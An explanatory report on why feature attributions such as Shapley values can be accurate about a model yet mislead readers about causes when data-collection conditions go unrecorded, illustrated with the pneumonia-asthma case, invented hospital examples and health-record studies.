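# When a Feature Attribution Is Right but the Inferred Cause Is Wrong: Unrecorded Data-Collection Conditions

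## What a feature attribution says, and what readers add to it

A feature attribution method scores how much each input of a machine-learning model contributed to a prediction. People use these scores to check a model before they rely on it, and to learn about the subject itself, such as which facts about a patient make death more likely. A score can be entirely correct about the model and still mislead readers about the subject, because the input may predict the outcome as a result of a data-collection condition that the dataset doesn't record.

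### The asthma rule

In a standard example, a large American project in the mid-1990s trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One of the models was a rule learner, which outputs if-then rules that a person can read. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that this model learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general.

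The rule reflected a real pattern in the data, although it looked like a mistake because doctors consider asthma a serious risk in pneumonia. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The model had information about patients' asthma history and survival, but none about intensive care.

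The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could read the way one reads a rule. On one of the datasets, they had an area under the ROC curve of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. This measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The team still decided not to use the networks on patients, reasoning that they had surely learned the asthma pattern too, and possibly similar patterns that no one would ever notice. It chose logistic regression instead because, although that model also gave asthma a negative weight, a person could find the weight and change it.

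Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% had died. They trained a newer model on 9,847 of these patients and kept the other 4,352 for testing. This model computes a separate score for each feature, adds scores for a few pairs of features, and converts the sum into a probability:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

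Here $y$ is death or survival, $\beta_0$ is a constant, and $g$ turns a probability into log odds. The asthma term was again negative. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain were also negative, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that those patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. They proposed either setting the asthma term to zero or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), a paper on a tool for editing such models, describes a later session in which researchers and a physician set the term to zero. It calls the edit conservative because asthma patients now get an average risk, though one might argue for a higher one.

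If a hospital had used the unedited model to decide admissions, asthma would have counted in favour of sending a patient home, and the patient would have lost the care that produced the low death rate. Ordinary testing would not have caught this. The study that assembled the data, *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997), drew its test patients at random from the same hospital records as its training patients. The asthma patients in the test set had therefore been treated under the same hospital practices, and a model that rated them low-risk would have scored well.

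Whether the asthma term is an error depends on what the model is used for. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, points out that an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care should keep the term because it makes the forecast more accurate.

### A score for each feature

The inputs of a model are its features. In the pneumonia data, these are 46 facts about each patient, such as age, temperature and history of asthma. The label is the outcome the model learns to predict, here death in hospital. For a model $f$ and a patient $x$ described by $d$ features, $f(x)$ is the prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes a feature attribution as a list of $d$ numbers that divides the credit for $f(x)$ among the features. In the additive model above, one can read the scores for single features directly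 from the terms. A neural network has no such terms, so a separate method has to compute the scores. When the input is an image or a text, software usually shows the scores as a saliency map, with highlighting over the pixels or words.

A widely used score is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. Start with no information about the patient and reveal the features one at a time, noting how far the prediction moves when each one appears. The movement depends on what came before, so repeat this for every possible order and take the average. For feature $i$:

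$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all features, $S$ is a set of features already revealed, and $v(S)$ is the prediction when only those features are available. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

In an example with invented numbers, a model predicts a patient's risk of death from two features, age and asthma. The prediction is 11% with no information, 18% given only that the patient is 80, 7% given only that she has asthma, and 12% given both. If age is added first, it raises the prediction by 7 points, and asthma then lowers it by 6. If asthma is added first, it lowers the prediction by 4 points, and age then raises it by 5. The Shapley values are each feature's average contribution over the two orders, +6 for age and −5 for asthma, and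 they sum to the one-point difference between 11% and 12%.

The formula does not specify what it means for a feature to be unavailable. The missing values can be drawn at random from all other patients, or only from patients who share the values already revealed. Sarpong and Commey note that the two choices agree only when the features are independent of one another. If the values come only from matching patients, a feature that the model ignores can still receive a nonzero score, because revealing it gives information about a feature that the model does use. So even the limited claim that a model uses a feature requires an attribution whose definition supports it.

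### Four claims

A reader who sees a negative score for asthma may take it as support for any of these claims:

1. Use: the model uses the asthma feature to compute its prediction.
2. Association: in these data, patients with asthma died less often.
3. Mechanism: asthma predicts survival because of what the name suggests, something in the disease or in the lungs of people who have it.
4. Intervention: changing the feature would change the outcome.

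An attribution is evidence only about whether the model used a feature. Readers add any further claims, including claims about cause, and experiments described later in this report show that they do so. A more exact attribution would not justify those causal claims, since different causal structures can yield identical scores, as the next section proves.

The association claim holds in the asthma case, but the score does not establish it. The 46 variables that Cooper and colleagues list include a count of ten diseases, one of which is asthma. Every patient with asthma therefore has a count of at least one, and the count has its own term in the additive model. A negative asthma term could in principle only offset part of the count term, even if asthma patients died exactly as often as everybody else. A model can even use a feature that has no association with the label if the feature removes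 noise from another one; statisticians call this a suppressor. The old rule is better evidence for the association because it compares patients who have asthma with pneumonia patients in general, whereas the asthma term is one weight in a long sum.

The reader goes wrong on the mechanism claim. "Asthma" names a disease of the airways, so a reader who trusts the score will look for a way that the disease, or perhaps the drugs for it, protects against pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues instead explain the score by what hospital staff did when they saw the word in a chart. Readers can make the same mistake with text. In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) found that the word "fit" predicts a negative review of a car product. People write it when a part did not fit, since a part that fits is too ordinary to mention.

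The intensive-care explanation is itself a claim about mechanism, so it also calls for caution. In his 2017 account, Caruana says that the team showed the rule to the doctors, who said the pattern was "probably" real and added that people with asthma watch their breathing and probably seek help sooner. Their opinion is informed and very plausible, but nobody could have checked it against the 46 variables, because none of them describes treatment. The records that Cooper and colleagues used also covered only patients admitted to a hospital. If doctors admitted asthma patients with milder pneumonia than they required of others, that alone could lower the death rate among admitted asthma patients. The intensive-care explanation has better support than the one about lungs, and that support comes from people who knew the hospitals.

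The intervention claim matters most for decisions. The project wanted to change where patients were treated, and Cooper and colleagues explicitly state the assumption this required, that a patient with a very low probability of dying in hospital would also have a very low probability of dying at home. One would expect this assumption to fail for asthma patients, because hospital care is the supposed reason for their low risk. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) had seen the difficulty in their own work on the same records, *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. Their rules were meant to choose between admission and home treatment, but they wrote that the model had learned the risk of dying as an inpatient, because it had only inpatients to learn from. So they renamed its two outputs "low risk" and "high risk".

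Data on patients treated at home help only in part. In a later study from the project, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), Cooper, Abraham and colleagues used data on patients treated at home and in hospital. Their best network recommended home treatment for 394 of 686 test patients. Hospitals had admitted 132 of those 394, and the researchers had to assume that these patients would have fared the same at home. Assigning patients to home or hospital at random would answer the question, but the 1997 paper rejects such a trial as unethical because some very ill people would be treated at home.

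### Conditions that no column records

The care that hospitals gave to asthma patients is an example of a collection condition, meaning a circumstance under which a data point was obtained, such as the site, device, operator, time, protocol or instructions to annotators. Collection conditions often mislead readers by acting as confounders, which are variables that influence both a feature and the label and so make them associated without either causing the other.

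Intensive care is not a confounder in this strict sense, because it doesn't affect whether a patient has asthma. A history of asthma leads to intensive care, which makes survival more likely. So as long as hospitals keep this practice, having asthma on the chart may really lower a patient's risk of dying, and the intervention claim is in a sense true. It becomes false when hospitals use the model to decide admissions and the practice ends.

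The pneumonia data do appear to contain a confounder in the ordinary sense. Most patients have a zero recorded for blood urea nitrogen, a blood test that can point to kidney damage, and the model lowers their risk. Caruana and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. If they are right, a patient's apparent health influences both the recorded value and the chance of death. The zero is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label only because of how the data were collected and fails when collection changes. At a hospital that ran the test on everyone, a missing result would no longer distinguish healthy patients. If the intensive-care explanation is right, the asthma feature is also a shortcut, because it predicts survival only under a particular hospital practice.

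A collection condition is unrecorded when it is absent from the data available to the person reading the attribution. This can happen in three ways.

If asthma patients came to hospital sooner because they watched their breathing, nobody may have recorded that. What gets recorded also depends on why the data were collected. MediQual, the company that compiled the hospital records, mainly wanted to compare death rates between hospitals after adjusting for how ill the patients were. Caruana (2017) concluded, in slides for a talk that August, that reusing data for a new purpose always carries risk.

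Sometimes data cleaning or de-identification removes the record of a data-collection condition. MediQual entered a zero both for a normal result and for a result that the chart did not mention, so no one using the database could distinguish the two. A reader of the blood-test score cannot tell whether it reflects healthy kidneys or a test that no doctor ordered. Caruana and colleagues noticed the coding because the graph for heart rate had a strange shape: 91% of patients had a heart rate of zero, and none had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Removing hospital names and exact dates to protect patients can also remove information about where and when the data were collected.

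Sometimes the condition is recorded in a file that the reader never receives. The 2005 study had columns for intensive care and for home or hospital treatment. The researchers reasonably left them out of the network's inputs, because a doctor deciding on admission cannot yet know them, and used them only as extra targets during training. An attribution over the inputs would not show a clinician that these columns existed. Column names can also hide a condition. In the 1997 data, "heart rate" means the most abnormal value from the first 48 hours in hospital, which a reader can learn from the paper but not from the name. In such cases, the reader can still ask for the missing column or the paper. For MediQual's zeros, someone would have to go back to the original charts, and only the people who were on the ward could supply what the charts left out.

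## Why a correct attribution cannot identify the cause

Nobody can now check why the asthma patients in the pneumonia records survived. If we invent a hospital, we can specify how its data arose and then compare the attribution with the true cause.

The hospital takes blood from 1,000 patients, 500 on a ward and 500 at an outpatient clinic. A patient is labeled ill if doctors diagnose an infection within the following week. On the ward 60% of patients are ill, and at the clinic 10%. Staff draw blood at night from 70% of the ward patients and 10% of the clinic patients. Within each site, the hour of the draw is unrelated to illness. On the ward, 210 of the 350 patients with night draws and 90 of the 150 with day draws are ill, which is 60% of each group.

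The dataset has a column for the hour but none for the site. Pooling the two sites gives these counts:

| | Ill | Well | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night draw | 215 | 185 | 53.75% |
| Day draw | 135 | 465 | 22.5% |

A model given only the hour does best by predicting the share of ill patients in each row, which is 53.75% for a night draw and 22.5% for a day draw. The base rate is 35%. With a single feature, there is only one order in which to reveal the features, so the Shapley value is the prediction minus the base rate, or +18.75 points for a night draw and −12.5 points for a day draw.

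Those scores are correct, because the model uses the hour and illness is more common among patients with night draws. But a reader would be wrong to conclude that night draws harm patients. The site influences both when staff draw blood and who is ill, so it is a confounder, and the scores cannot reveal it because it is unrecorded.

### Two worlds with the same data

A different hypothetical hospital has no separate ward and clinic. Staff pick 400 of its 1,000 patients at random for night draws. Being woken makes these patients lose sleep, which weakens them, and 215 of the 400 fall ill, compared with 135 of the 600 who sleep through. We call this the sleep world, and the hospital with two sites the site world. The table of counts is the same in both.

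The attribution must then be the same too. Write $P(X,Y)$ for the joint distribution of the features and the label, $T$ for the training procedure and $A$ for the attribution method. Training turns the data into a model $f$, and the method turns the model, a patient $x$ and perhaps a sample of other patients' features into scores:

$$f = T\big(P(X,Y)\big), \qquad \phi = A\big(f, x, P(X)\big)$$

Two worlds that share $P(X,Y)$ share $f$, and therefore share $\phi$. They need not share the effect of changing the hour. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, $do(\text{night})$ means moving every draw to the night, as opposed to looking at the patients who happened to have night draws:

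$$\text{Site world:}\quad P(\text{ill} \mid do(\text{night})) = 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.35$$

$$\text{Sleep world:}\quad P(\text{ill} \mid do(\text{night})) = 0.5375$$

The same score would correspond to a different effect in each world, so no rule for converting scores into effects can be right in both. This is true of Shapley values, saliency maps and any other method that uses only the model and the data. Data from ten million patients would only give more precise estimates of the same four proportions, and a test set from the same hospital would show the same accuracy in either world.

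*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) reports a similar result for causal relations among the features themselves. In a small linear model with two features, the ordinary conditional scores are the same whether one feature causes the other, a common cause drives both, or the two influence each other in a cycle.

Moving every draw to the daytime would cut illness from 35% to 22.5% in the sleep world, but in the site world it would disrupt the ward's routine without preventing any illness.

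### Adding the site

Suppose someone in the site world finds the old patient lists and adds a column for site. The best model now predicts 60% for every ward patient and 10% for every clinic patient, and does not use the hour. For a ward patient with a night draw, the prediction is 25 points above the base rate, and the attribution has to divide those 25 points between site and hour.

Site and hour are associated, so the two ways of filling in unrevealed features now give different answers. The marginal variant draws the missing values from all patients. If the hour is revealed first, the site is still an even mix of ward and clinic, so the average prediction stays at 35%, and revealing the site then raises it to 60%. If the site is revealed first, the prediction rises to 60% and the hour changes nothing. In both orders the site adds 25 points and the hour adds 0, so those are the Shapley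 values.

The conditional variant fills in missing values only from patients who match the values already revealed. Of the 400 patients with night draws, 350 are on the ward, so revealing the hour first raises the average prediction by 18.75 points, to 0.875 × 60 + 0.125 × 10 = 53.75%. Revealing the site then adds 6.25 points. In the other order, revealing the site adds all 25 points and revealing the hour adds none. Averaging over the two orders gives the site +15.625 and the hour +9.375.

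A clinic patient with a night draw also gets +9.375 for the hour and −34.375 for the site, even though the model would predict 10% for that patient at any hour.

### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal variant is the right one. In their simplest example, a model has two binary inputs that always agree in the data, and its output copies $x_1$. Changing $x_2$ never changes the output, but when both inputs are 1, the conditional variant gives $x_2$ a score of one quarter, while the marginal variant gives it zero.

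Janzing and colleagues make a causal argument, but it is about the program. An algorithm's inputs cause its output, and a user can change one input while leaving the others alone. So to find the effect of setting one input, one should average over the usual values of the others, without adjusting them to match it. Janzing and colleagues offer this as a correction to the theory behind SHAP, a popular package for computing Shapley values. The theory used conditional averages, which the code approximated with marginal ones. They argue that the code was already correct, and that other researchers who tried to improve the approximation were making it worse.

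They also ran experiments with linear models, on simulated data and on smartphone measurements, and found that marginal scores came closer to the truth than conditional ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they defined a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the mean. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) point out in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that this is the formula for the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so the experiments used the marginal score as the standard for judging both variants.

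Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model responds to, so the scores should be "true to the model". Chen and colleagues trained a model on loans from a peer-to-peer lender, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their averages. The predicted odds of default fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking.

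A biologist looking for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug has little interest in one particular model, because many models may predict equally well, and a sparse one tends to pick a single gene from a correlated group. For this purpose, Chen and colleagues want scores that are "true to the data". They took gene measurements from leukaemia patients, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. Ranking genes by a sparse linear model's conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by its marginal scores. A model that spreads its weights over correlated genes did about as well with marginal scores. It took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

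Critics of marginal averaging object that it can require predictions for patients who could not exist. If the clinic closed at dusk, marginal averaging would still need a prediction for a clinic patient with a night draw. Critics of conditional averaging object that it gives credit to features the model doesn't use as inputs. Chen and colleagues trained a model of five-year mortality on 25,535 people from a national health survey and left out body mass index. Conditional averaging still gave body mass index a share of the credit, because it correlates with waist circumference and the other inputs. Chen and colleagues see a use for this, since a model can still depend on a sensitive attribute through its correlates after the attribute is removed.

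The choice remains controversial, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), but settling it either way would not justify a causal claim about patients. The literature often calls the marginal variant "interventional", which is easy to misread because the intervention only changes a number fed into the program. Janzing and colleagues state that they are not discussing causes in the world outside the computer. The loan experiment likewise measured predicted odds and did not change anyone's ability to repay a loan.

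"True to the data" means true to the correlations in the data. In the gene experiment, every cause of the simulated response had its own column, and nothing unrecorded influenced both a gene and the response. A good ranking there is not evidence that rankings will be good on data with an unrecorded confounder. In the hospital example, the conditional variant gives the hour 9.375 points because the hour carries information about the site. That could help someone looking for leads, but it would mislead someone who reads the scores as a list of causes. If the site column is removed again, both variants go back to giving the hour +18.75 points.

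### Measurement on suspicion and selection

Structures other than a confounder could also have produced the hospital's table. Suppose that patients are already infected when staff draw blood, and that nurses who notice a fever at night take blood at once instead of waiting for the morning. Of the 350 ill patients, 215 (about 61%) have night draws, compared with 185 of the 650 well patients (about 28%). These are the same four counts as before, but now illness influences the hour of the draw, so moving the draws would not change who is ill.

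*Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2021) illustrates this kind of reversal with students' grades. If hours of study determine grades, a teacher can use grades to estimate how long each student studied. The estimate may be good, but giving a student extra points does not change how long she studied. A model can use an effect to predict its cause, and the attribution looks the same as it would if the feature caused the outcome.

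The hour would then also be a shortcut. It predicts illness because a nurse has already noticed something, and it would stop predicting it if the hospital introduced a fixed schedule for blood draws. If the label were a later event such as death, the severity of the illness would be a confounder because it would influence both the hour and the label. Caruana and colleagues suspected this structure behind the missing blood tests in the pneumonia data.

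A selection effect can also produce the table. In this scenario, there are originally 1,405 patients, and the hour of the draw is unrelated to illness. Of the 400 patients with night draws, 215 are ill, and of the 1,005 with day draws, 540 are ill, which is about 54% in both groups. During the day, a transfer team moves 405 of the 540 ill patients to another hospital, and their records never reach the dataset. That leaves 600 patients with day draws, 135 of them ill. Night draws are associated with illness only among the patients who remain in the dataset.

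In a causal diagram, entry into this dataset is a collider, a variable that two others both influence. Two unrelated causes become associated when an analysis includes only cases with a particular value of the collider. Adding entry as a column would not help because everyone in the table has the same value, "included". An analyst would need information about the missing patients. The pneumonia records carried a similar risk because they covered only patients admitted to a hospital.

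### Suppressors

In all of these cases, the feature was associated with the label in the data. A model can also depend heavily on a suppressor, which is a feature that has no such association.

Suppose that the laboratory's blood analyser drifts during the day. Its reading for a patient, $x_1$, is the sum of a signal $z$, which is +1 for ill patients and −1 for well ones, and the drift $\eta$. Technicians also run a blank sample, whose reading $x_2$ consists of the drift alone. The model can then subtract one reading from the other:

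$$x_1 - x_2 = (z + \eta) - \eta = z$$

Subtracting the blank reading from the patient's sample reading identifies every ill patient correctly. The blank reading alone can't distinguish ill patients from well ones, since high blank readings are equally common in both groups. Yet if an ill patient's sample reads 3, the blank reads 2, and both readings average zero, the marginal Shapley values are +3 for the patient's sample and −2 for the blank. A reader might then look for a reason why high blank readings protect people. The arithmetic comes from a toy example that Haufe and colleagues published in 2014, and the laboratory setting is only illustrative.

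Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what many attribution methods do in a more general version. Each of the two features contains random noise, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation of $c$ between them, and only $x_1$ contains the signal. The best possible classifier gives them the weights

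$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\, c\, \frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive scaling constant. The second weight is nonzero whenever the noise is correlated, and it can be more than twice the size of the first. The marginal Shapley value of the suppressor is $w_2 x_2$, so it inherits the problem.

Conditional Shapley values also generally give the suppressor a nonzero attribution. Revealing the suppressor first does not change the average prediction, because it carries no information about the label. Revealing it after $x_1$ changes the prediction, because it shows how much of $x_1$ was noise. The attribution is the average of the changes under the two orders.

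Wilming and colleagues found the same for several other common techniques, including LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction, and integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from a reference input. They also found it for pixel flipping, a standard check on whether an attribution is faithful to its model. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already reported, from a simulation with 64 features, that most methods highlight suppressors. According to *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), a translucent watermark over an animal in a photograph can act as a suppressor.

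Wilming and colleagues chose a definition that requires an important feature to be associated with the label, so they count a nonzero score for a suppressor as a failure. The score of −2 for the blank sample is accurate as a claim about what the model uses, but a reader who takes it as a claim about association with the label will be mistaken.

Some techniques gave the suppressor exactly zero. One plots the model's average prediction among cases that share a value of the feature. For the blank sample, this plot is a flat line. Such techniques assess one feature at a time, so they can miss features that matter only in combination. For example, if two unrelated exposures each affect half of all patients, and patients fall ill exactly when they have one exposure but not both, the two exposures together predict illness perfectly even though neither predicts it alone.

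### Shapley values with a causal context

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, try to keep the combinations and remove the misleading part. Their running example is a patient who ignores the doctor's instructions and eats breakfast before a diabetes test. The measured blood glucose $G$ depends on the grams of carbohydrate eaten, $C$, on whether the patient has diabetes, $Y$, and on noise $U$:

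$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

In the simulated population, 15% of people have diabetes, and diabetes is unrelated to what they ate. But ordinary Shapley values give a large breakfast a negative score, as though it protected against diabetes. If a patient has a glucose reading of 140 after eating 20 grams of carbohydrate, diabetes is practically the only explanation, and its probability is above 99%. If the patient ate 100 grams, breakfast accounts for most of the reading, and the probability drops below 3%. Glucose is a collider because breakfast and diabetes both raise it, and breakfast is a suppressor.

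The remedy is to change how the other features enter the calculation. In the usual formula, one asks how much a feature $X_j$ adds once one has observed the features in a set $S$. In cc-Shapley, short for "causal context Shapley", one asks how much it adds once somebody has set the features in $S$ by intervention:

$$I_{do(S)}(X_j) = E[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - E[Y \mid do(S)]$$

The weights over the sets $S$ do not change. If an experimenter fixed a patient's glucose at 140, the value would no longer reflect either breakfast or diabetes, and knowing about breakfast would not help predict the diagnosis. The score for breakfast becomes zero. Information about breakfast still counts, but toward the score for glucose, because a glucose reading is more informative when one knows what the patient ate.

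Martin and Haufe tested the idea on three more problems. In a simulation with glucose, long-term blood sugar and body mass index, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective, while cc-Shapley gave it the expected positive score. They also generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each and measured how the coefficient of one feature changed when they took a second into account. When the second feature was mainly a collider, observing it often changed the coefficient substantially, but intervening on it did not. Finally, in published measurements of eight proteins, ordinary Shapley values gave one protein, PKC, a mixed or negative score for predicting another, PKA, although PKC alone has a slight positive association with PKA. The cc-Shapley scores kept the positive sign.

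The simulations are convincing because the researchers specified the causal structure themselves. The protein result is harder to judge. The main sign of success is that the new scores are more similar to the scores for each protein on its own, and Martin and Haufe agree that those single-protein scores are an incomplete measure of importance.

The method also needs a diagram of which variables cause which. In the simulation with 3,000 systems, an algorithm recovered the diagrams from the data, but it relied on linear relations and non-Gaussian noise. Martin and Haufe say that a valid diagram often requires expert knowledge, and they assume there are no hidden confounders outside the diagram. The number of models to fit grows very quickly with the number of features, and the method does not carry over directly to images, where a given pixel has no fixed meaning.

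In the hospital without a site column, the assumption about hidden confounders fails. The hour is the only feature, so there is no context to intervene on, and cc-Shapley gives a night draw the same +18.75 as before. With the site in the table and the correct diagram, in which the site influences both the hour and illness, the scores for a ward patient with a night draw come out as follows:

| Method | Site | Hour | Sum |
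|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley | +25 | 0 | +25 |
| Conditional Shapley | +15.625 | +9.375 | +25 |
| cc-Shapley | +25 | +9.375 | +34.375 |

The hour keeps half of its 18.75 points because cc-Shapley is designed to keep a feature's own association with the label, whatever its source. Otherwise, glucose would get no credit in the diabetes example, since it does not cause diabetes there. The drawback is that an association due to a confounder also remains, and the scores no longer add up to the gap between the prediction and the base rate.

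Another method, do-Shapley, which Martin and Haufe discuss, intervenes on the scored feature as well. It would correctly assign the hour zero points in the site world and 18.75 in the sleep world, but only because the analyst had already specified which world applied. In the diabetes example, it assigns zero to both glucose and breakfast.

### When a causal reading is justified

An attribution can have a causal reading if the right assumptions hold. Zhao and Hastie set them out for the partial dependence plot, a common way of showing how a model responds to one feature. To draw it, one sets the feature to some value for every patient in the data, leaves the other features as they are, and averages the predictions. One then repeats this for other values. If $X_C$ stands for all the other features, the height of the curve at $x_j$ is

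$$\mathrm{PD}_j(x_j) = \int f(x_j, x_C)\, dP(x_C)$$

Zhao and Hastie noticed that this is the same formula as Pearl's back-door adjustment, which gives the effect of an intervention from data that nobody collected by experiment:

$$E[Y \mid do(X_j = x_j)] = \int E[Y \mid x_j, x_C]\, dP(x_C)$$

The two agree if the model's predictions are close to the true average outcome for each combination of features, and if the other features satisfy Pearl's back-door criterion. The criterion has two parts:

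1. None of the other features is an effect of $X_j$.
2. The other features block every back-door path between $X_j$ and the label, meaning every path in the causal diagram that begins with an arrow pointing into $X_j$.

Holding the site fixed blocks the back-door path hour ← site → illness. With the site in the hospital's table, the partial dependence curve for the hour is flat, because setting every draw to night or every draw to day gives the same average prediction, 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 10 = 35%. This is the correct causal answer for the site world. In a model that adds up a term for each feature, the marginal Shapley value is the height of this curve minus its average, so it has a causal reading under the same conditions.

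The first part of the criterion explains why adding columns does not always help. In housing data from 506 areas around Boston, Zhao and Hastie found that homes further from the main employment centres tended to cost more, but a model predicted higher prices closer to the centres when the other features were held fixed. Those features include crime, which is plausibly an effect of location, so holding them fixed removes part of location's effect. Similarly, if a history of asthma led to intensive care in the pneumonia data, including intensive care in the model would show how asthma relates to outcomes at a fixed level of care, rather than how asthma patients fared under the hospitals' usual practice.

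The second part can also fail when an analyst includes the wrong variable. Holding a collider fixed opens a path that was closed, as happened with glucose. The analyst cannot determine from the data alone which features to adjust for. Zhao and Hastie ask for a good model, knowledge of the causal structure and a suitable plot, and they still treat the result as a hypothesis to check in a more carefully designed study. Sarpong and Commey write that researchers who report attributions rarely state the assumptions about how the data arose that a causal reading would need.

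An unrecorded confounder breaks the second part, and no choice among the existing columns can fix it. The integral covers only the features in the table. If the site is not among them, the path from the hour through the site to illness stays open, and the partial dependence curve rises from 22.5% for day draws to 53.75% for night draws. The model is as accurate as the data allow and the plot represents it correctly, but the effect the plot seems to show does not exist. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* makes a related criticism of causal explanation methods, which it says assume that nothing unmeasured confounds the features and the model's predictions.

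Zhao and Hastie add that people who collect data for prediction usually neglect the knowledge needed to check the back-door criterion. They have little reason to record who drew the blood or where. To distinguish the site world from the sleep world, an analyst needs a record of the site to adjust for, an outside influence on the hour that can serve as an instrumental variable, or permission to reschedule some of the draws.

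## Re-analyses of health records and text datasets

In the invented hospital, the hour of a blood draw predicted illness because it gave information about where the patient was. Real hospital records contain a similar pattern. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals in the year to July 2006. They asked whether a laboratory test predicts survival through its result or through being ordered at a particular time.

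### Laboratory tests and survival

The study covers 272 tests with numeric results. For each patient and test, the researchers randomly picked one occasion from that year, giving almost 8.9 million observations. The label was whether hospital records showed the patient as alive in July 2009, three years after that year ended.

They first left out the test results and gave a model only a patient's age, sex and race, and whether the patient had had the test. After a strict correction for the number of comparisons, having the test was associated with higher or lower survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). For 211 of these, tested patients were more likely to die, and blood gas tests had some of the highest odds of death. The other 22, including cholesterol tests and the prostate test PSA, were associated with better survival. Doctors at the two hospitals typically order cholesterol and PSA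 tests at routine check-ups.

Next they compared test results with timing. The result variables were the measured value and any flag marking it as abnormally high or low. The timing variables were the hour, the weekday, and whether the patient had taken the same test before. If a patient had two consecutive tests of the same kind, further models used both tests and the number of hours between them. These were generalized additive models, like the later pneumonia model.

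The researchers had enough data to build two-test models for 210 tests. For 36 of them, neither results nor timing improved on age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than results did for 118 of the remaining 174 (68%, or 56% of all 210). The best single predictor was most often the time between the two tests (76 tests), followed by the measured value (56) and the hour of day (47). Results still added information, since a model with both kinds of variable did best for 127 tests. When the researchers predicted readmission within 30 days instead of survival, timing was the better predictor for 56 of 70 tests.

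They work through the white blood cell count in detail. An abnormal count is usually bad news: 94.3% of patients with a normal count survived, compared with 86.7% of those with a low count and 87.9% of those with a high one. But timing can cancel this difference or reverse it, as these survival rates show:

| | Normal count | Low count | High count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour of the test | 85.4% (4 am) | 93.0% (4 pm) | 91.4% (4 pm) |
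| Day of the test | 87.8% (Sunday) | 87.4% (Wednesday) | 88.8% (Wednesday) |
| Time since the last test | 78.9% (under a day) | 97.4% (a year or more) | 95.3% (a year or more) |

Agniel and colleagues explain that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night and rarely repeat a test within a day unless something worries them. A patient's visible condition is then a confounder, and the data usually have no column for the doctor's impression of it. Kervezee, Dashti and colleagues (2024) write in *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* that health records document what happens to a patient and when, but not why.

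Early-morning tests can also be routine. Kervezee and colleagues note that hospitals draw blood then so that results are ready for the ward round three or four hours later. A 4 am test may therefore mean only that the patient was in hospital, not that anyone was alarmed. The Boston data partly support this. Early-morning tests were much more likely than afternoon tests to come from inpatients. Controlling for the clinical setting explained some but not all of the association between hour and survival, whereas adding the site explained all of it in the invented hospital. The rest of the Boston association could come from doctors' concern, staff schedules, or daily changes in some blood values.

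Agniel and colleagues deliberately used very simple models that each used one type of test. A model that was also given a patient's diagnoses and medication would probably rely less on the hour of a blood test, so the 68% figure does not estimate how heavily a working clinical model would rely on timing.

### A daily rhythm in blood glucose

Few readers would conclude from the white-cell data that drawing blood at night kills people. Agniel and colleagues remark that no clinician would delay a test to improve a patient's chances. A mistaken causal inference is easier to make when there is a ready biological explanation for the hour's apparent effect, as there is with blood glucose. The body's internal clock affects glucose production and the response to insulin, so a 24-hour pattern in glucose readings looks like an effect of that clock.

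Egi, Bellomo and colleagues (2007), in *Circadian rhythm of blood glucose values in critically ill patients*, looked for a daily rhythm in the blood glucose records of 8,307 intensive-care patients. According to Kervezee and colleagues, researchers first attributed the daily variation to the body clock. Vogelzang and colleagues, in a 2007 letter in the same journal, then traced it at least partly to how hospitals take measurements. Staff check sicker patients' glucose more often, while a stable patient may get only a routine morning check.

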